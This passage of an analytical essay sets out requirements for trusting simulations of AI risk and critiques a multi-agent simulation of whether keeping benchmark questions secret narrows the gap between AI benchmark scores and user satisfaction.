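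Luo and colleagues focus on how governments use the results. They want an official record of who commissioned a simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it, and they want the commissioning body to have no control over the validation. They would also involve the people being simulated in the design and let them contest the conclusions. They warn that even a result that everyone regards as provisional can gain authority once it enters the policy record, and that later modellers may then calibrate their own work against it.

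The table groups the requirements by what the model is used for. Ranking policies also requires everything listed for generating hypotheses, and setting a threshold requires the whole list. Requirements marked "Inferred" follow from the failures of earlier models, but nobody cited here has stated them as conditions for trusting simulations of AI risk.

| Use | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
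| Generating hypotheses | Publish the program and the evidence for each rule | Inferred from the review of 536 pandemic models |
| | Rerun it with new seeds, prompts and language models, and with rules removed | *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*; Ye and colleagues |
| | Compare the result with the simplest calculation that could produce it | Inferred from the simulation of lost skill |
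| | Name an observation that would count against the hypothesis | Inferred from models that fit any data |
| Ranking policies | Test by experiment the mechanisms that decide the ranking | Inferred from equifinality |
| | Get the same ranking from models with different structures | The AI risk modelling workshop |
| | Compare policies of equal cost, and report how often the ranking reverses | Inferred from the overreliance simulation and Report 9 |
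| | Have outsiders validate the model, and record who made each choice | Luo and colleagues |
| Setting a threshold | Fix the acceptable error and the baselines in advance, then beat the baselines on new data | *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* |
| | Show that forecast ranges contain the outcome as often as they should | Inferred from the COVID-19 forecasting hubs |
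| | Repeat the tests when the AI systems change | Inferred from the simulated AI race |

A threshold is a figure that triggers action, such as 40% in a rule that banks must stop handing over loan decisions once AI makes 40% of them. Setting one requires the most evidence because the model has to be right about the level of risk as well as about which policy is better. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model's forecasts go seriously wrong less than 5% of the time. Even if no forecast fails, this takes 59 independent tests, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. At one forecast a quarter, that is almost 15 years. Testing in many countries at once would be quicker, but if they all use the same few AI models, their results are not independent.

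### Inside *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*

Companies use tests called benchmarks to show how good their AI is. If the questions are public, a company can train its AI on them, so some evaluators keep the questions secret. Dave and colleagues studied whether this secrecy brings scores closer to how satisfied users are with the AI.

Their simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It describes each company's AI by six numbers, for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to act as an agent. A run lasts 40 rounds, each standing for a month:

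1. Each company divides its budget between research, safety and product work, and its AI improves accordingly.
2. The evaluator scores every AI and publishes a leaderboard.
3. Companies compare their scores with what they expected and revise their guesses about what each benchmark rewards.
4. Chance produces incidents, such as security breaches, and the media report on the month.
5. Customers choose suppliers, the regulator decides whether to intervene, and the funders hand out money for the next round.

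In one version, language models make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, and written rules control everyone else. In a second version, written rules control everyone.

Four benchmarks exist at the start, and nine more appear during the run. A benchmark's score is a weighted sum of the six abilities, plus noise. Customers' satisfaction is also a weighted sum, with weights that reflect their needs. The *gap* is the score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

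Making a benchmark private does three things in the program. Scores appear only every third round, the amount of noise can change, and the secret questions weight the abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. The different weights turn out to matter most. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the AI's level of ability *i*, they change the score, and so the gap, by

Σ *c<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>private</sup> − *w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>public</sup>).

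Suppose an AI scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning. On a medical benchmark that gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, its overall score is 0.57. If the secret questions weight the two equally, the score rises to 0.60, although the AI has not improved. If customer satisfaction is 0.55, the gap between it and the score grows from 0.02 to 0.05.

In the runs with language models, making all 13 benchmarks private shrank the gap on ten and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten pairs of runs. In the version with written rules, the gap changed in the same direction as in the language-model runs on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

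### Checking the finding

Dave and colleagues included a good negative control, in which the benchmarks kept their public weights but their results arrived late, as those of private benchmarks do. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce, so the delay does not explain the pattern. They also repeated the runs with two other language models, three times per condition, and found much the same ordering.

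Another check shows that little of the result depends on the interacting actors. Each AI's abilities at the end of a run with written rules were scored under both sets of weights. This scoring alone gave the right direction on all 13 benchmarks and accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect. Secrecy barely changed what the companies built, at least in that version. In a further test, a statistical formula that used only starting conditions explained 97% of the variation in how much the gap changed, and adding information about how each run ended raised that by 0.2 percentage points.

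One defense of the simulation is that the weighted sum fails on three benchmarks when applied to the starting abilities. The pattern appears only after companies have spent three simulated years on what benchmarks reward. Another is that the 97% comes mostly from fixed differences between benchmarks, so it is a poor measure of what the run contributes. Both points are fair. Even so, a reader could get the main idea, that secret questions may reward the wrong ability, from the medical example above, and the run adds only a guess about which abilities will be strong after those three years.

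That guess depends on weights that Dave and colleagues set by hand. They rate each of 12 assumptions as *calibrated* (fitted to outside data), *anchored* (supported in outline by data or literature) or *stipulated* (chosen without direct evidence). Six are wholly stipulated and three are partly stipulated. Only one, the reporting delay, is calibrated, and the control had already ruled it out as the cause.

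The paper bases the difference between public and private weights on how strongly scores on related real benchmarks correlate. This is weak support, because if AI systems good at coding also tend to be good at medicine, a coding test and a medical test will correlate strongly even though they measure different abilities. The results also depend on other choices. When the first set of benchmarks included one on specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the version with written rules. When only customers with a strong need for safety counted, four of the 13 results changed direction.

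A more basic omission is that no company in the simulation can raise a public score by memorising the answers, even though evaluators keep questions secret largely to stop companies from training on them. Dave and colleagues treat memorisation as one of several things represented by the difference in weights. The simulation therefore can't be used to compare the main benefit of secrecy with the side effect seen in its results.

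The simulation does well on the table's requirements for generating hypotheses. Its developers published the code, rated their assumptions, tested it without the suspected cause and with different language models, and compared the result with a simple formula, even though the comparison was unflattering. They say the finding needs a test on real leaderboards, but they do not test whether any real benchmark's secret questions shift credit in the way they describe.

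The simulation does not meet the requirements for ranking policies. Nobody has tested its central mechanism outside the program. Its two versions share the same scoring rules, so their agreement does not test those rules. Dave and colleagues also did the validation themselves. The versions disagreed on a separate question, whether an evaluator that takes fees from AI companies makes the market more concentrated. Concentration rose in the version with written rules and fell in two runs with language models. Dave and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from so few runs. The requirements for setting a threshold hardly apply, because they judge the model only on the direction and order of effects.

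Their description of the simulation as a hypothesis generator is therefore fair, and they are more careful than most modellers in this field. But they claim more in a few sentences. For example, "there is no neutral benchmark suite" reads as a fact about the world. An evaluator who saw only that sentence might stop using secret questions because of a result based on invented weights.

### Cheaper ways to get an answer

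Computing was a small part of the cost. A run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about an hour and cost $1 to $2, so the main set of 50 runs cost at most $100. Almost everything the simulation lacks would have to come from experiments, surveys and independent reviewers, which cost far more than extra runs.

For the question about secret tests, a direct experiment would probably be a better use of effort than a simulation. An evaluator could write a private version of an existing benchmark, estimate from other tests what each version rewards, and predict which released AI systems will do better or worse on the private one. The evaluator could then score the systems and ask users with matching needs how satisfied they are. This would take months, use real AI systems and capture the effect of any memorised answers. It would not show how companies redirect their research over the next three years, which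 is the best reason to run a simulation, but the version of the simulation with written rules suggests that this effect is small.

Monitoring can detect harms that no modeller thought to include, but its weakness is delay. Suppose the share of loan decisions that no human checks doubles every six months and a government needs a year to act. The government must then start when the share is a quarter of the dangerous level. If one model puts that level at 40%, the government must start at 10%. If another model puts it at 20%, the government must start at 5%, which is six months earlier. A government that could accept acting six months early would not need to settle which model is right. If the share doubled every three years instead, the two starting points would be three years apart, and better evidence about the dangerous level would be much more valuable.

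A detailed simulation is easiest to justify when researchers have measured several mechanisms separately but can't work out by hand what they do together. The two routes by which failures spread, each harmless alone, were simple enough to add together by hand. With twenty routes, some of which weaken others, researchers might use a simulation to find the dangerous combinations, and could then test those first on real AI agents in a closed environment.
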